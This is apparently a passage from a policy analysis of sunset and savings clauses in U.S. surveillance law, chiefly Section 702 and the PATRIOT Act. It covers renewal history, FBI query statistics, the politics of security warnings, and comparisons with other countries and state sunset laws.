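### Continuity or pressure

The events of June 2026 illustrate the case for a savings clause. The last votes before the lapse were decided largely by a dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies. Without the clause, that dispute would have ended collection on roughly 350,000 targets overnight, and restoring it might have taken time. In 2024, the Press Herald quoted the warning that "You can't just flip a switch and turn it back on again."

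Reformers rely on the clause as well. In a briefing, the Brennan Center accused the program's supporters of trying to push members into a renewal without a warrant requirement by claiming that collection would "go dark" on 12 June. Members who know that collection will continue can vote against a bill they dislike without fearing an immediate loss of intelligence.

The objection is that the deadline then no longer puts pressure on the people who run the program. They had the same powers on 13 June as on 11 June, and would keep them for nine months, so the executive could miss the date with almost no immediate consequence. In this instance the delay may still favor reformers, who have hopes for the next Congress, but only because of the timing. With a certification approved in March and an election two years away, the same clause would simply have given the program most of another year.

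The clause also only delays the loss of authority. If nothing changes before 17 March 2027, the program will lose authority over all its targets at once, as it would have in June. Agencies can limit the damage only by moving their most important targets to other legal powers before then. The first two requests in Cotton and Grassley's letter, to identify those targets and find alternatives, were sensible for that reason, whatever one thinks of the third. A shorter protected period of perhaps two or three months would allow some of that work and restore the pressure sooner. It would be too short to prepare individual orders for more than a small fraction of the targets, so the program's supporters would still fear its end.

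The PATRIOT Act clause lets the government keep using the expired powers in older cases, so it never faces a day when it must do without them everywhere. The powers apply to fewer cases as investigations close and suspects die or go to prison. This avoids a sudden loss, but the pressure for a new law never returns. The Justice Department can still get a handful of orders a year, and it has had little reason to ask Congress for a renewal that would probably bring limits.

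## What renewals have added and taken away

Congress has not always imposed limits when renewing these powers, though the Justice Department had reason to expect them. Of the seven renewals that lasted longer than four months, those in 2010, 2011 and 2012 changed only the expiration date. The renewals in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024 also changed other parts of the law, though not always to reduce the government's power.

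### Records and telephone data

In 2006 Congress let recipients of Section 215 orders challenge them before the FISA Court. It also raised the standard for an order by requiring the government to show that the records were relevant. Senior FBI officials had to approve requests for library, medical and tax records, and the Justice Department's inspector general had to audit the bureau's use of the power. Sununu's companion bill let recipients challenge the secrecy of an order after a year.

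Congress used the same legislation to change the rules on national security letters, which have no expiry date. It gave recipients the right to go to court to challenge a letter or the ban on talking about it. Lower courts had already ruled against the government in cases about these letters, and Lawfare attributes the delay in the 2006 renewal to unresolved questions from that litigation. Congress therefore used a bill prompted by the sunset deadline to respond to the lawsuits.

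The higher standard did not prevent the largest use of Section 215. In May 2006, less than three months after Bush signed the renewal, the FISA Court approved the bulk collection of telephone records. It accepted that the records as a whole were relevant because investigators needed them to find terrorists' unknown contacts.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 cut surveillance powers more than any other renewal. The NSA had to stop collecting telephone records in bulk, and the records stayed with the phone companies. With the FISA Court's approval, the government could get the records of a suspect's number and of numbers up to two steps away from it. Congress also banned bulk collection through pen registers and national security letters, though neither power was due to expire. It required yearly public counts of U.S.-person queries but exempted the FBI, and ODNI says that exemption lasted until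 April 2024.

### The 2018 rules on queries

Before 2018, the FBI's general privacy procedures included the standard for its searches of Section 702 data. In the 2018 renewal, Congress required separate querying procedures, which the FISA Court reviews each year with the certification. Congress also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches about Americans that sought only evidence of a crime.

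The FBI never applied for one of these orders, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), although the Justice Department reported several violations of the rule. In 2021 the FISA Court considered a report that the bureau had made no crime-only searches about Americans in three months, and said this "strains credulity".

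The querying procedures had more effect. In October 2018 the court found that FBI staff had made so many unjustified searches that the procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. From 2019, staff had to record a reason for each U.S.-person query before reading the Section 702 messages it returned.

In 2018, Congress also restricted "abouts" collection, which gathers messages that mention a target but are not to or from one. The NSA had stopped this collection in 2017. The 2018 law let the government restart it after notifying Congress, but the 2024 act removed that option.

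### What Congress restricted and expanded in 2024

The 2024 act followed years of reports that FBI staff had misused the data. They had searched it, without the factual basis the rules required, for information on people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Congress now required a supervisor or attorney to approve each U.S.-person query in advance, except when the search might help prevent death or serious injury. The Justice Department had to audit every such query within 180 days. The act banned most searches that sought only evidence of a crime, and barred political appointees from helping to approve sensitive searches. The FBI also had to notify members of Congress, with some exceptions, when it searched for their names.

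Much of the rest put existing FBI rules into law. The bureau already required written reasons, annual training, special approval for sensitive searches and escalating discipline for repeated errors. Putting them in a statute still matters because the executive branch can change its own rules without a vote. For example, Attorney General Barr authorized the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing by memorandum in 2020, and in March 2025 the FBI told the office that it would lose its independent status and its assistant director.

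But the statute also gave the FBI a reason to relax a stricter rule. The bureau had required an attorney to approve searches connected with academics, and dropped that requirement after Congress left academics off its list of sensitive categories. Congress also set the audit requirement to end by 20 April 2026, which was then the expiry date of Section 702.

The same act expanded the power in three ways, the most disputed of which widened the class of companies that the government can compel to help. The old definition covered phone companies, email and cloud services, and other communication providers with access to the messages themselves. After a classified FISA Court ruling, Congress added "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store messages.

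The literal wording of the new definition could cover a company that rents out space for computer servers, or a contractor that maintains an office's network, even if neither offers a communications service. Congress exempted places used primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Goitein (2026) called the change a "radical expansion" in testimony and urged Congress to reverse it. The definition's wording supports the concern about who could receive a directive, but it doesn't show how many companies have received one because of the change.

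Congress also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and required procedures that allow agencies to check all foreigners seeking to travel to the United States against the collected data. The FISA Court rejected the first drug certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's privacy rules were too loose, then approved a revised one in April. The number of Section 702 targets rose 30 percent between 2023 and 2025. ODNI does not say how much of this increase came from the new drug authority, and the number had already been rising in most years.

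The House amendment that failed on a 212 to 212 tie would have generally required a warrant, or an individual FISA order, to read Americans' messages in the Section 702 data. One more vote in favor would have added that requirement to the House bill, which could have made it the greatest reform of Section 702 instead of a modest one. The deadline was the same in either case.

Courts have since taken up the question the House left unresolved. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a search of the stored data must be reasonable in its own right, even if the original collection was lawful. In February 2025, a district judge applied that ruling and held that the government generally needs a warrant for a U.S.-person query. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the judge still allowed the evidence because agents had reasonably believed their searches were legal.

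### The fall in FBI searches

The number of FBI searches has fallen, but most of the fall came before the 2024 act. Supporters of the act often cite this number to defend it. Himes told The American Prospect (2026) that the act's roughly fifty reforms had had a "very substantial positive effect".

| Year ending 30 November | FBI U.S.-person queries | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
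| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These figures count each search term once, however many times staff used it. Older reports counted repeated searches, which is why Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Comparing the older figure for 2022 with the newer one for 2023 would exaggerate the decline. One American may also account for several terms, such as a name, email addresses and a passport number, so the newer figures don't show how many people were searched for.

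Another counting rule inflates the totals. FBI staff can run many terms together in a "batch job", and if one term relates to an American, the bureau counts them all. Batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers caused most of the jump in 2021, so 2020 is a better starting point for measuring the decline.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff pick out the people in contact with a target and read their messages. The FBI had not treated this as a query, so it did not count these searches or apply the new approval rules to them. It disabled the filter in early 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes the filter more favorably, as a menu for narrowing a search. Nobody has published how often staff used it, so some of the apparent decline may have come from staff using the filter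 instead of running searches that the FBI counted.

The FBI's letter to Congress about the 2025 figure did not explain the increase, The Record reported. One possible cause is the government's duty to look for evidence that could help criminal defendants. Searches for that purpose rose by 968, from 113 to 1,081, while the overall total rose by 1,895. These searches could account for up to half of the overall increase, but probably less, because their count includes duplicates.

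### How much of the fall came before the act

The FBI had been changing its rules for five years by the time Congress passed the 2024 act.

| Date | Change | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Staff must record a reason for each U.S.-person query | FISA Court ruling |
| June to August 2021 | Searches exclude Section 702 data unless staff choose to include it | Justice Department leadership |
| June 2021 | An attorney must approve batch jobs of 100 or more searches | FBI |
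| Fall 2021 | Staff must write out their reasons instead of picking from a menu | FISA Court criticism |
| March 2022 | Sensitive searches need special approval | Justice Department leadership |
| June 2023 | Repeated errors bring escalating consequences | FBI, after inquiries from Congress |
| September 2023 | An attorney must approve every batch job; reasons come before the search | FBI |
| April 2024 | A supervisor or attorney must approve each U.S.-person query | 2024 act |

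The change of summer 2021, when FBI systems stopped searching Section 702 data by default, seems to have had the largest effect. Before then, staff often searched the data without meaning to. The FISA Court compared three months before the change with three months after it, and said the new default was the "only apparent explanation" for the steep drop in searches.

Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly total fell by about 847,000, and 94 percent of that drop had happened by November 2023. The two declines were closer in proportional terms, about fifteenfold from 2020 to 2023 and tenfold in the following year, when the 2024 act was passed.

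But even that last fall began before the act. The reporting year started on 1 December 2023, 141 days before Biden signed the act. At the previous year's average rate, staff would have used about 22,000 terms in those 141 days, but they used only 5,518 in the whole year. Even if they used all of those before the act, the rate had already dropped by about three-quarters. The new rule on batch jobs probably contributed. Attorneys approved 61 in the nine months to August 2023, but only one in the next six months.

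The quality of searches followed a similar pattern. Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022. In the year after the act it was below 1 percent, with 68 failures in 9,089 U.S.-person queries, 37 of them typing errors. The inspector general relied on the department's judgments about these searches and did not examine them individually.

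The act probably helped reduce the number of searches. Congress had made approval and auditing much more extensive, and witnesses told the inspector general that the approval forms, repeated audits and fear of discipline discouraged staff from making searches. Some worried that the FBI might miss threats as a result. But the FBI, the department and the inspector general have not analyzed why the number fell, so it is uncertain how much of the drop came from the act and how much from earlier rules.

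An April 2026 staff report from PCLOB, a federal board that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy, found that the 2024 reforms had been good for privacy so far, but that it was too early to evaluate them fully. The board had only one of its usual five members at the time. In Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the board was no longer the independent, multi-member body Congress designed.

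Opponents of a warrant requirement cite the decline in searches as evidence that internal rules are enough, while Just Security argues that fewer searches make warrants more practical. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target, which Just Security estimates would eliminate 62 to 98 percent of warrant applications. At the 2025 number of searches, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The FISA Court, which received 257 proposed applications in 2025, could probably handle the lower number. The higher number would require a much larger court, or other judges to share the work.

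### Whether the deadlines caused the reforms

Berman concluded in 2013 that sunsets had not led Congress to reevaluate counterterrorism powers in any meaningful way. The record supported that view, since the three most recent long renewals at the time had changed only the expiration date. The next three, in 2015, 2018 and 2024, all made other changes to the law. Both periods had deadlines, so deadlines alone cannot explain the difference. Snowden's leaks and the later reports of FBI misuse are better explanations.

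But the leaks did not change the law on their own. In July 2013, seven weeks after the first reports, the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to stop funding the bulk telephone program. In 2014 the House passed a reform bill, but a similar bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Congress passed a reform only in June 2015, after Section 215 had expired. This sequence is the best evidence for Lawfare's claim that the program might have survived without a sunset.

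Bulk collection under Section 215 might have ended even without the sunset. On 7 May 2015, a federal appeals court held that the section had never authorized the program. The judges did not order an immediate halt, in part because Congress was already debating the expiring law. Without a sunset, the government would still have had to overturn the ruling or ask Congress for clearer authority to continue the program. The deadline did clearly affect when the reform happened.

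For FBI searches, the most effective pressure came from the FISA Court and the Justice Department. The 2021 changes came more than two years before the next sunset deadline, so they are hard to attribute to an upcoming vote in Congress. The court had its own annual deadline because the government needs its approval for a new certification each year. The 2018 renewal also gave the court separate querying procedures to review, although it had already reviewed the FBI's search standard as part of the older privacy procedures.

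There is a stronger case for crediting Congress with the changes of 2023. The FBI introduced its new discipline rules that June, six months before Section 702 was due to expire, after members had asked what happened to staff who broke the rules. This fits Lauenroth's argument that an agency facing a renewal vote has a reason to show restraint. If the FBI acted for that reason, a sunset can produce reform before the vote, and a count of what Congress added to each bill would miss it. But the FBI was also under pressure from the court, and no public evidence shows how much each pressure contributed.

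Lauenroth's contrast between Section 702 and the 2001 authorization to use military force is suggestive, but the two differ in more than the sunset. The FISA Court reviews Section 702 every year, while courts usually refuse to rule on how a president uses military force. The authorization therefore lacked both a deadline and an active court, and the comparison can't show which mattered more. Congress can also repeal a power that has no sunset. It repealed the separate 2002 authorization for the Iraq war through the annual defense bill in December 2025, but only after 23 years.

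Permanent surveillance powers are a closer comparison. Congress has changed several of them, but mostly through bills that renewed expiring powers. It tightened the rules on national security letters in 2006 and 2015. In response to the errors in the Carter Page applications, it also used the 2024 act to require the government to tell the FISA Court about evidence favorable to a surveillance target. Without the Section 702 deadline, supporters of that requirement would have needed another bill.

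## Whether a security justification makes renewal more likely

An expiry date gives reformers a bill to amend, but it also lets the government warn about what could happen if the power lapses. One explanation for the long run of renewals is that these warnings leave legislators little real choice. Voters can blame members who opposed renewal if an attack follows a lapse, but most people never find out when a renewed power has reduced their privacy, and those who do rarely blame a particular member. The executive also has the intelligence, so few legislators can speak about threats with as much authority.

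An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a member sees a 1 percent chance of a serious attack during a lapse and a 50 percent chance that voters would then blame the lapse, and rates the resulting damage to his or her career at 100. The expected damage from voting no is 0.01 × 0.5 × 100, or 0.5. If the power is renewed, the member sees a 20 percent chance that an abuse becomes public, a 5 percent chance that voters then connect it with the vote, and career damage of 10. The expected damage from voting yes is 0.2 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.1. Voting yes is safer for the member, even though a publicized abuse is twenty times as likely as an attack.

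The result changes if a savings clause keeps the power in effect after its expiry date, because voters then have less reason to blame the lapse for an attack. If the chance of blame falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, the expected political damage from voting no falls to 0.05, half that from voting yes. The clause can therefore weaken the political pressure to renew as well as the practical need.

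Members of Congress have reason to fear being blamed for their votes on security. In 2002 Senator Max Cleland, a Georgia Democrat who had lost three limbs in Vietnam, was defeated after his opponent ran an advertisement that showed Osama bin Laden and attacked Cleland's votes on a homeland security bill. But Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the PATRIOT Act, won re-election in Wisconsin in 2004 by about eleven points. Many other things affected both elections.

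### Warnings in 2015, 2020 and 2024

President Obama made the blame argument openly in 2015. Two days before the deadline, he warned that the Senate's inaction could allow an attack that the expiring powers would have prevented. Rand Paul, who was delaying the bill, complained on the Senate floor that some people secretly wanted an attack so they could blame him. Paul later called the remark hyperbole.

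Paul held out anyway, and the powers lapsed for two days. Officials are not known to have blamed any attack on the gap. Later evidence also weakened the case for the most disputed program. The federal privacy board reported in 2020 that the telephone records program that replaced bulk collection had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. This is not evidence about the value of the roving wiretap, which lapsed on the same night.

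The warnings were less effective in 2020 because the executive was divided in March and opposed the renewal bill in May, which let Republicans vote no on security grounds. The argument that legislators renew powers to avoid blame for an attack assumes that the executive wants renewal. Once Trump and his attorney general opposed the bill, Republicans who voted no had little reason to fear that either would blame them if an attack followed.

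Before the 2024 deadline, the executive was again united and the warnings were severe. FBI Director Christopher Wray told senators that losing Section 702 would be a form of unilateral disarmament. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April and the path for reauthorization* (2026) quotes former intelligence officials who wrote of "the brink of a self-inflicted national security calamity". The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, said a lapse might later be judged one of the worst intelligence failures of our time.

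Congress missed that deadline by only a few hours, too short a time to test any of these predictions. Supporters of the program now say that information from Section 702 helped stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna four months later. If so, this is good evidence for the value of the collection but much weaker evidence for the danger of missing the deadline. The FISA Court had approved another year of collection in early April 2024, so the savings clause would have kept the program running in August even if Congress had never acted.

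### The warnings of June 2026

Section 702's 2026 deadline fell at the start of the World Cup, which the United States was co-hosting, and three weeks before the country's 250th anniversary. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Trump was pressing Congress to renew the program because of the tournament. In a Senate speech on 9 June, Thune (2026) said that it would "go dark" in four days without help from Democrats. After the House rejected the last extension, Speaker Johnson told reporters he prayed there would be no "serious calamity" in the next few weeks, according to The Washington Times (2026).

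Thune supported his warning with figures for 2025. Section 702 information appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary that agencies prepare for the president. It appeared in 62 percent of the items in a similar CIA publication, but in 24 percent of the NSA's intelligence reports.

The 63 percent figure counts every article in the president's daily brief that draws on at least one report containing Section 702 information, and an article may draw on several reports. Since 24 percent of NSA reports contain such information, an article based on three NSA reports chosen at random would have a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.76³) of including it, and one based on four would have a 67 percent chance. Analysts actually choose reports for their importance, and other agencies also supply Section 702 material. But the example shows that the program could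 appear in most of the articles while most of the material behind them came from elsewhere.

Party leaders openly assigned blame. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that anyone voting no was "voting to undermine America's national security", Fox News (2026) reported. The Senate Republican Leader's *Democrats Are Shuttering America’s Strongest Counterterrorism Tool* (2026) called the lapse unprecedented, although there had been a lapse of a few hours in April 2024.

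These attacks failed to move enough votes, partly because opponents could blame someone else. A Fox reporter asked Hakeem Jeffries whether Democrats would lose sleep if something happened while the law was expired. Jeffries answered that Trump should, because he had chosen Bill Pulte to run the intelligence agencies. In February, Brookings had pointed out that Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and so would bear the main responsibility for a lapse. Republican opponents could not shift the blame as easily, but 19 still voted no. One, Tim Burchett of Tennessee, said he was tired of hearing that people were going to die.

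Some senators also told the public that collection would continue. Jack Reed, a Democrat, said the program was operative until March, and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said the situation was less dire than some thought. A no vote is easier to defend when colleagues in both parties are saying this.

Opponents of renewal still risked being blamed for an attack. *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse* (Reilly and Tiron, 2026) reported that the authorities had arrested several people accused of planning to attack a martial arts event at the White House on Sunday 14 June, two days after the lapse. The FBI learned of the plot from a suspect's relative rather than from surveillance. If the attack had succeeded, opponents would have had trouble explaining that collection had never stopped.

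Predictions that the lapse would immediately blind the government proved wrong. On 17 June, Senator Warner said that telecommunications companies were "so far" still allowing the surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse* later reported that they were still cooperating and that the urgency had faded. A House Republican told the paper that this cooperation made it very difficult to renew the law in the long term. A lapse without visible harm may therefore make the next dire warning less believable.

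George Croner, a former NSA lawyer, changed his emphasis after Section 702 lapsed. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The clock is ticking on America's most important intelligence program* (2026), written before the April deadline, he called for a permanent Section 702 and said that letting it expire during the conflict with Iran would be "unparalleled legislative malfeasance". He later told Fox News that people should not worry about the missing statute for now, though he expected companies to grow more uncomfortable about cooperating without one.

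Democrats won both chambers in November, less than five months after Republicans blamed them for the lapse. Members can therefore sometimes let a security power expire without their party losing the next election. But voters had many other concerns, and no attack had made the lapse a campaign issue, so the result can't be used to predict what would happen to members after an attack.

### Why a quiet lapse proves little

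The absence of a known attack since June is very weak evidence about whether Section 702 is necessary, because the agencies have kept using it. It would be weak evidence even if collection had stopped completely. Suppose the program prevents one major attack every five years on average, and that such attacks occur independently of one another. Over the 176 days from the lapse to 5 December 2026, stopping collection would then lead to about 0.1 extra attacks on average, with a 91 percent chance of none. For the two-day lapse of 2015, the same assumptions give about a 99.9 percent chance of none.

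The 2020 lapse has lasted long enough to be a better test. If the expired PATRIOT Act powers had been preventing attacks at the same rate, and the government had lost them entirely, the chance of at least one extra attack by now would be about three in four. But the government kept the powers for older investigations, and it has other ways to investigate new suspects. Investigators also might not know, or might not say publicly, that an expired power would have stopped a particular attack.

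Most intelligence also has less visible uses than stopping attacks. If an agency misses a foreign cyberattack or misjudges a negotiation, the harm may appear years later or never become public. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a lapse caused any attack that occurred during it.

Officials' behavior may be better evidence of how dangerous they think a lapse would be. President Bush threatened to veto a 21-day extension in 2008, and the Justice Department preferred a lapse to the Senate's amended bill in 2020. After the 2026 lapse, Trump demanded that Congress combine the renewal with his voter identification bill, which had failed to win a simple majority in two Senate test votes that spring. He also delayed the confirmation of Jay Clayton, whose arrival might have eased Democrats' objections. These choices don't fit a belief that every day without the statute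 put lives at serious risk, but they would make sense if officials believed the savings clause made waiting safe.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

Other countries' experience partly supports the idea that security powers rarely expire. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, the political scientist John Finn compared anti-terrorism sunsets in several countries and concluded in 2010 that expiry was extremely rare. In Britain, for example, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in November 1974 and set it to expire after six months. Through renewals and re-enactments, it lasted until a permanent law replaced it in 2001.

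After 2001, British renewal debates were often thin. University of Birmingham researchers found that only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister who proposed the renewal, spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing indefinite detention without trial for foreign terrorism suspects. In 2006, only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. In 2016, a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on a five-year renewal of the measures that had replaced control orders. Committee member Richard Arkless said he had expected to learn how the measures had worked so far but had heard nothing about it.

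Two of Britain's harshest security powers ended despite earlier renewals. Parliament renewed detention without trial in 2003 and 2004, but in December 2004 the country's highest court ruled it incompatible with human rights law, and the government replaced it with control orders in March 2005. The other power let police hold terrorism suspects without charge for up to 28 days, twice the previous limit. Parliament had to renew it each year. In 2010 a newly elected coalition government renewed it for six months while reviewing counter-terrorism law, then let it expire in January 2011.

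Parliament did not defeat a government seeking renewal in either case. A British government with a majority can usually win a renewal after a short debate, so these powers ended only when ministers stopped asking for them, once because of a court ruling. A lack of information also favours keeping whatever is already in force. In the 2009 debate on 28-day detention, Baroness Neville-Jones, then an opposition spokeswoman on security, said she could not support "a change with real potential implications for security" after such a short debate and without information on the current threat.

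Canada's Parliament rejected its government's attempt to renew two counterterrorism powers. A 2001 law let police arrest people to prevent a terrorist act and let judges compel people to testify in terrorism investigations. Both powers would expire in early 2007 unless each chamber passed a resolution to extend them. Stephen Harper's Conservative government lacked a majority in the House of Commons. The Liberals, who had created the powers while in office, voted with two smaller parties against the extension, and the resolution failed by 159 to 124.

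Police had never used the arrest power, and no one had ever testified under the power to compel testimony, so Harper could not cite past successes to justify renewing them. The law also fixed the wording of the renewal resolution in advance, which made it hard to offer the Liberals extra safeguards in exchange for their votes. Fear of terrorism was not enough to save the powers in 2007, but it may have helped in April 2013, when Parliament voted to restore both nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

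Australia comes closest to the pattern that critics of sunsets describe. In 2003 its Parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, compel people to answer questions and hold them for up to seven days to gather intelligence. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) explains that the opposition agreed because the powers would end after three years, a period its leader called a "test run". A parliamentary committee that reviewed the powers in 2005 recommended renewing them for five years, but in 2006 Parliament renewed them for ten.

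Bret Walker, an independent monitor, reported in 2012 that he considered the questioning power effective and wanted to keep it, but could find no situation, real or hypothetical, that required the detention power. ASIO had never asked to use the detention power. In 2014, during the fighting in Iraq and Syria, Parliament nevertheless extended both powers to September 2018 and ordered another review. It adopted only one of Walker's six recommendations for limiting them, a narrow one that removed a power to kill people who were avoiding custody.

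Parliament repealed the detention power, which had never been used, when it rewrote the questioning rules in 2020. The power had lasted seventeen years because renewing it was easier than admitting that ASIO did not need it. Scrutiny before the original vote had achieved more. The first draft would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention through repeated two-day periods. Parliament changed both provisions after long debates and several committee inquiries.

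### Other American security laws

A security purpose doesn't guarantee renewal, even when the power is much less controversial than surveillance. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and pay companies to expand production. Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, usually with little public attention. But Congress let the temporary parts of the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole Gulf War. During the lapse, officials relied on other laws to give military orders priority.

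The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. It had a ten-year sunset and wide support from business. Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the committee responsible, opposed a simple extension, and the act lapsed on 30 September 2025 as a government shutdown began. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November restored the protections, but only until 30 January 2026.

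A program to protect chemical plants from terrorists had even stronger support. It required about 3,200 high-risk plants to meet security standards and let them check workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. The program lapsed on 28 July. The Senate could have overcome his objection by spending several days on the bill, but its leaders gave other business priority. No later renewal is known.

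The blame argument does not easily explain that case. If members feared blame for every weakened defense against terrorism, a program with almost no opponents in the House should have been easy to save. The difference is probably that few voters had heard of the program and the administration never made its expiry a national issue. Legislators seem to feel pressure from a security label only when somebody with influence publicizes the threat and the deadline.

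### Temporary laws outside security

Congress also keeps many temporary laws going that have nothing to do with security. The most famous cases had quite different endings.

| Law | First enacted | What happened at the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of voting changes, mainly in southern states | 1965 | Congress renewed it four times; the Supreme Court disabled it in 2013 |
| Independent counsels to investigate senior officials | 1978 | Congress renewed it twice, let it lapse in 1992, restored it in 1994 and let it end in 1999 |
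| Ban on many semiautomatic weapons | 1994 | Expired at its first deadline, in 2004 |
| Bush tax cuts | 2001 and 2003 | Congress extended them in 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013 |
| Larger health insurance subsidies | 2021 | Congress renewed them in 2022; they expired at the end of 2025 |

The Voting Rights Act received more support than any long renewal of Section 702. In 2006 the House extended it for 25 years by 390 to 33, and the Senate agreed by 98 to 0. Reasons other than fear of an attack can therefore make members of Congress very reluctant to let a law expire. Some laws protect groups that would be angry to lose them, and the end of a tax cut raises voters' taxes on a known date. Congress also uses short extensions outside surveillance, and has passed more than thirty since 2017 to keep the federal flood insurance program running.

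State governments offer a larger set of decisions. After Colorado passed a sunset law for its agencies in 1976, dozens of states adopted similar laws. Baugus and Bose report in *Sunset Legislation in the States* that in several states most of the agencies and laws under review survived, many of them with changes. The usual national figure, a termination rate of roughly one in five, comes from a survey by the campaign group Common Cause in the early 1980s. It covers the first reviews, when legislatures could close boards that were already largely inactive.

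The threat of termination seems to have weakened with repetition. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy cites a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, which found that twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews. The states' reasons were the cost, lobbying by interest groups and the small number of agencies that the reviews had ended. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a research group, Quandt suggests that agencies learned how to survive a review and that the process became routine. Renewal of these agencies became a habit without a security justification.

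Baugus and Bose think legislatures use sunset reviews mainly as a bargaining tool. Part-time state legislators know less than the agencies they oversee, and a believable threat to end an agency lets them demand changes. On that view, a low termination rate can mean that agencies are giving legislators what they want. Similarly, a high renewal rate for surveillance powers would not mean that sunset clauses had failed if each renewal added real limits.

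Quandt's summary is based on a study he wrote with Tanner Jones, which covers the states from 1963 to 2022. It is the largest recent test of sunset laws, but it measured economic output per person, not how often legislatures ended an agency. Quandt and Jones compared states before and after they adopted sunset laws with states that had not yet adopted them. They also compared individual states, such as Tennessee, with a weighted mix of other states whose output had followed a similar path before the law.

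According to Quandt, output per person was on average about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, higher within ten years of adoption. The Cicero Institute's *New Research*, published by Quandt's employer, gives a range of 27 to 60 percent for laws that put end dates on agencies. These effects are extraordinarily large for a law that reviews agencies. The extra output probably exceeds the reviewed boards' total spending, so the reviews would have had to remove rules that were holding back a large part of the state's economy.

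Much of the gain more likely arose because the states that adopted sunset laws were already on a different economic path. Most adopted them within a few years of 1976, when oil prices were rising and people were moving to the South and West. Quandt reports that excluding states without a good match makes the average effect meaningfully smaller. In Tennessee, where new regulations expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, the estimated gain was about $3,000 per person. New Hampshire and Utah had positive but inconclusive results.

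The panel therefore can't show whether security powers survive more often than other temporary laws. Its most relevant finding is that the gains came early and then tapered off, which is consistent with the first review having most of the effect. The PATRIOT Act partly fits that pattern. Congress made final decisions on fourteen provisions at the first serious review, but the largest cuts came nine years later.

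### Comparing the renewal rates

On the closest available measure, security powers and state agencies survived at about the same rate. Excluding short extensions, Congress continued the surveillance powers at eight of ten deadlines, counting late renewals and the 2008 replacement. If roughly one in five state agencies ended, the agencies' survival rate was also about 80 percent.

The match is partly luck. With only ten decisions, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the surveillance rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. That interval is valid only if the decisions were independent, and they weren't, because many of the same members voted on the same few powers. To reliably distinguish a renewal rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent, a researcher would need about 200 independent decisions of each kind. The foreign and other American cases can't supply the missing data, since several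 of them are well known because the power ended.

The comparison is harder still because security powers and other laws tend to get sunsets for different reasons. Legislators tend to put end dates on the security powers they trust least, as they did with Section 215, and leave the rest permanent. They often put end dates on other laws for budget reasons or out of habit, including programs that almost everyone expects to continue. If security powers with sunsets are more controversial than the average temporary law, Congress would probably end more of them, all else being equal. The security justification could therefore make renewal more likely even if both groups are renewed at similar rates.

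A better comparison would use temporary laws that were equally controversial when they passed. The weapons ban and the independent counsel law are reasonable candidates. The weapons ban ended after ten years, and the independent counsel law ended after twenty-one, including a lapse of about eighteen months. The disputed PATRIOT Act powers lasted about eighteen years and Section 702 almost eighteen. The security justification may have kept these powers in force longer than the weapons ban, but two examples are too few to say how much longer.

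The evidence is stronger on when a security argument works. It was most effective when the executive wanted the power, the public was paying attention, and a government majority or a united party could pass the renewal. British ministers had such a majority, and Australia's main opposition party usually supported renewal. Harper had neither a majority nor the main opposition party's support in 2007. The US Congress gives opponents more ways to stop a bill, so a president's warning can fail there if opponents unite out of distrust of the president, as happened in June 2026.

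## Secret evidence and the renewal vote

Distrust of a president can defeat a renewal, but legislators have a harder time judging the power itself because much of the evidence about how it works is classified. What members can learn depends largely on their committee assignments and what the executive agrees to release.

### What members can find out

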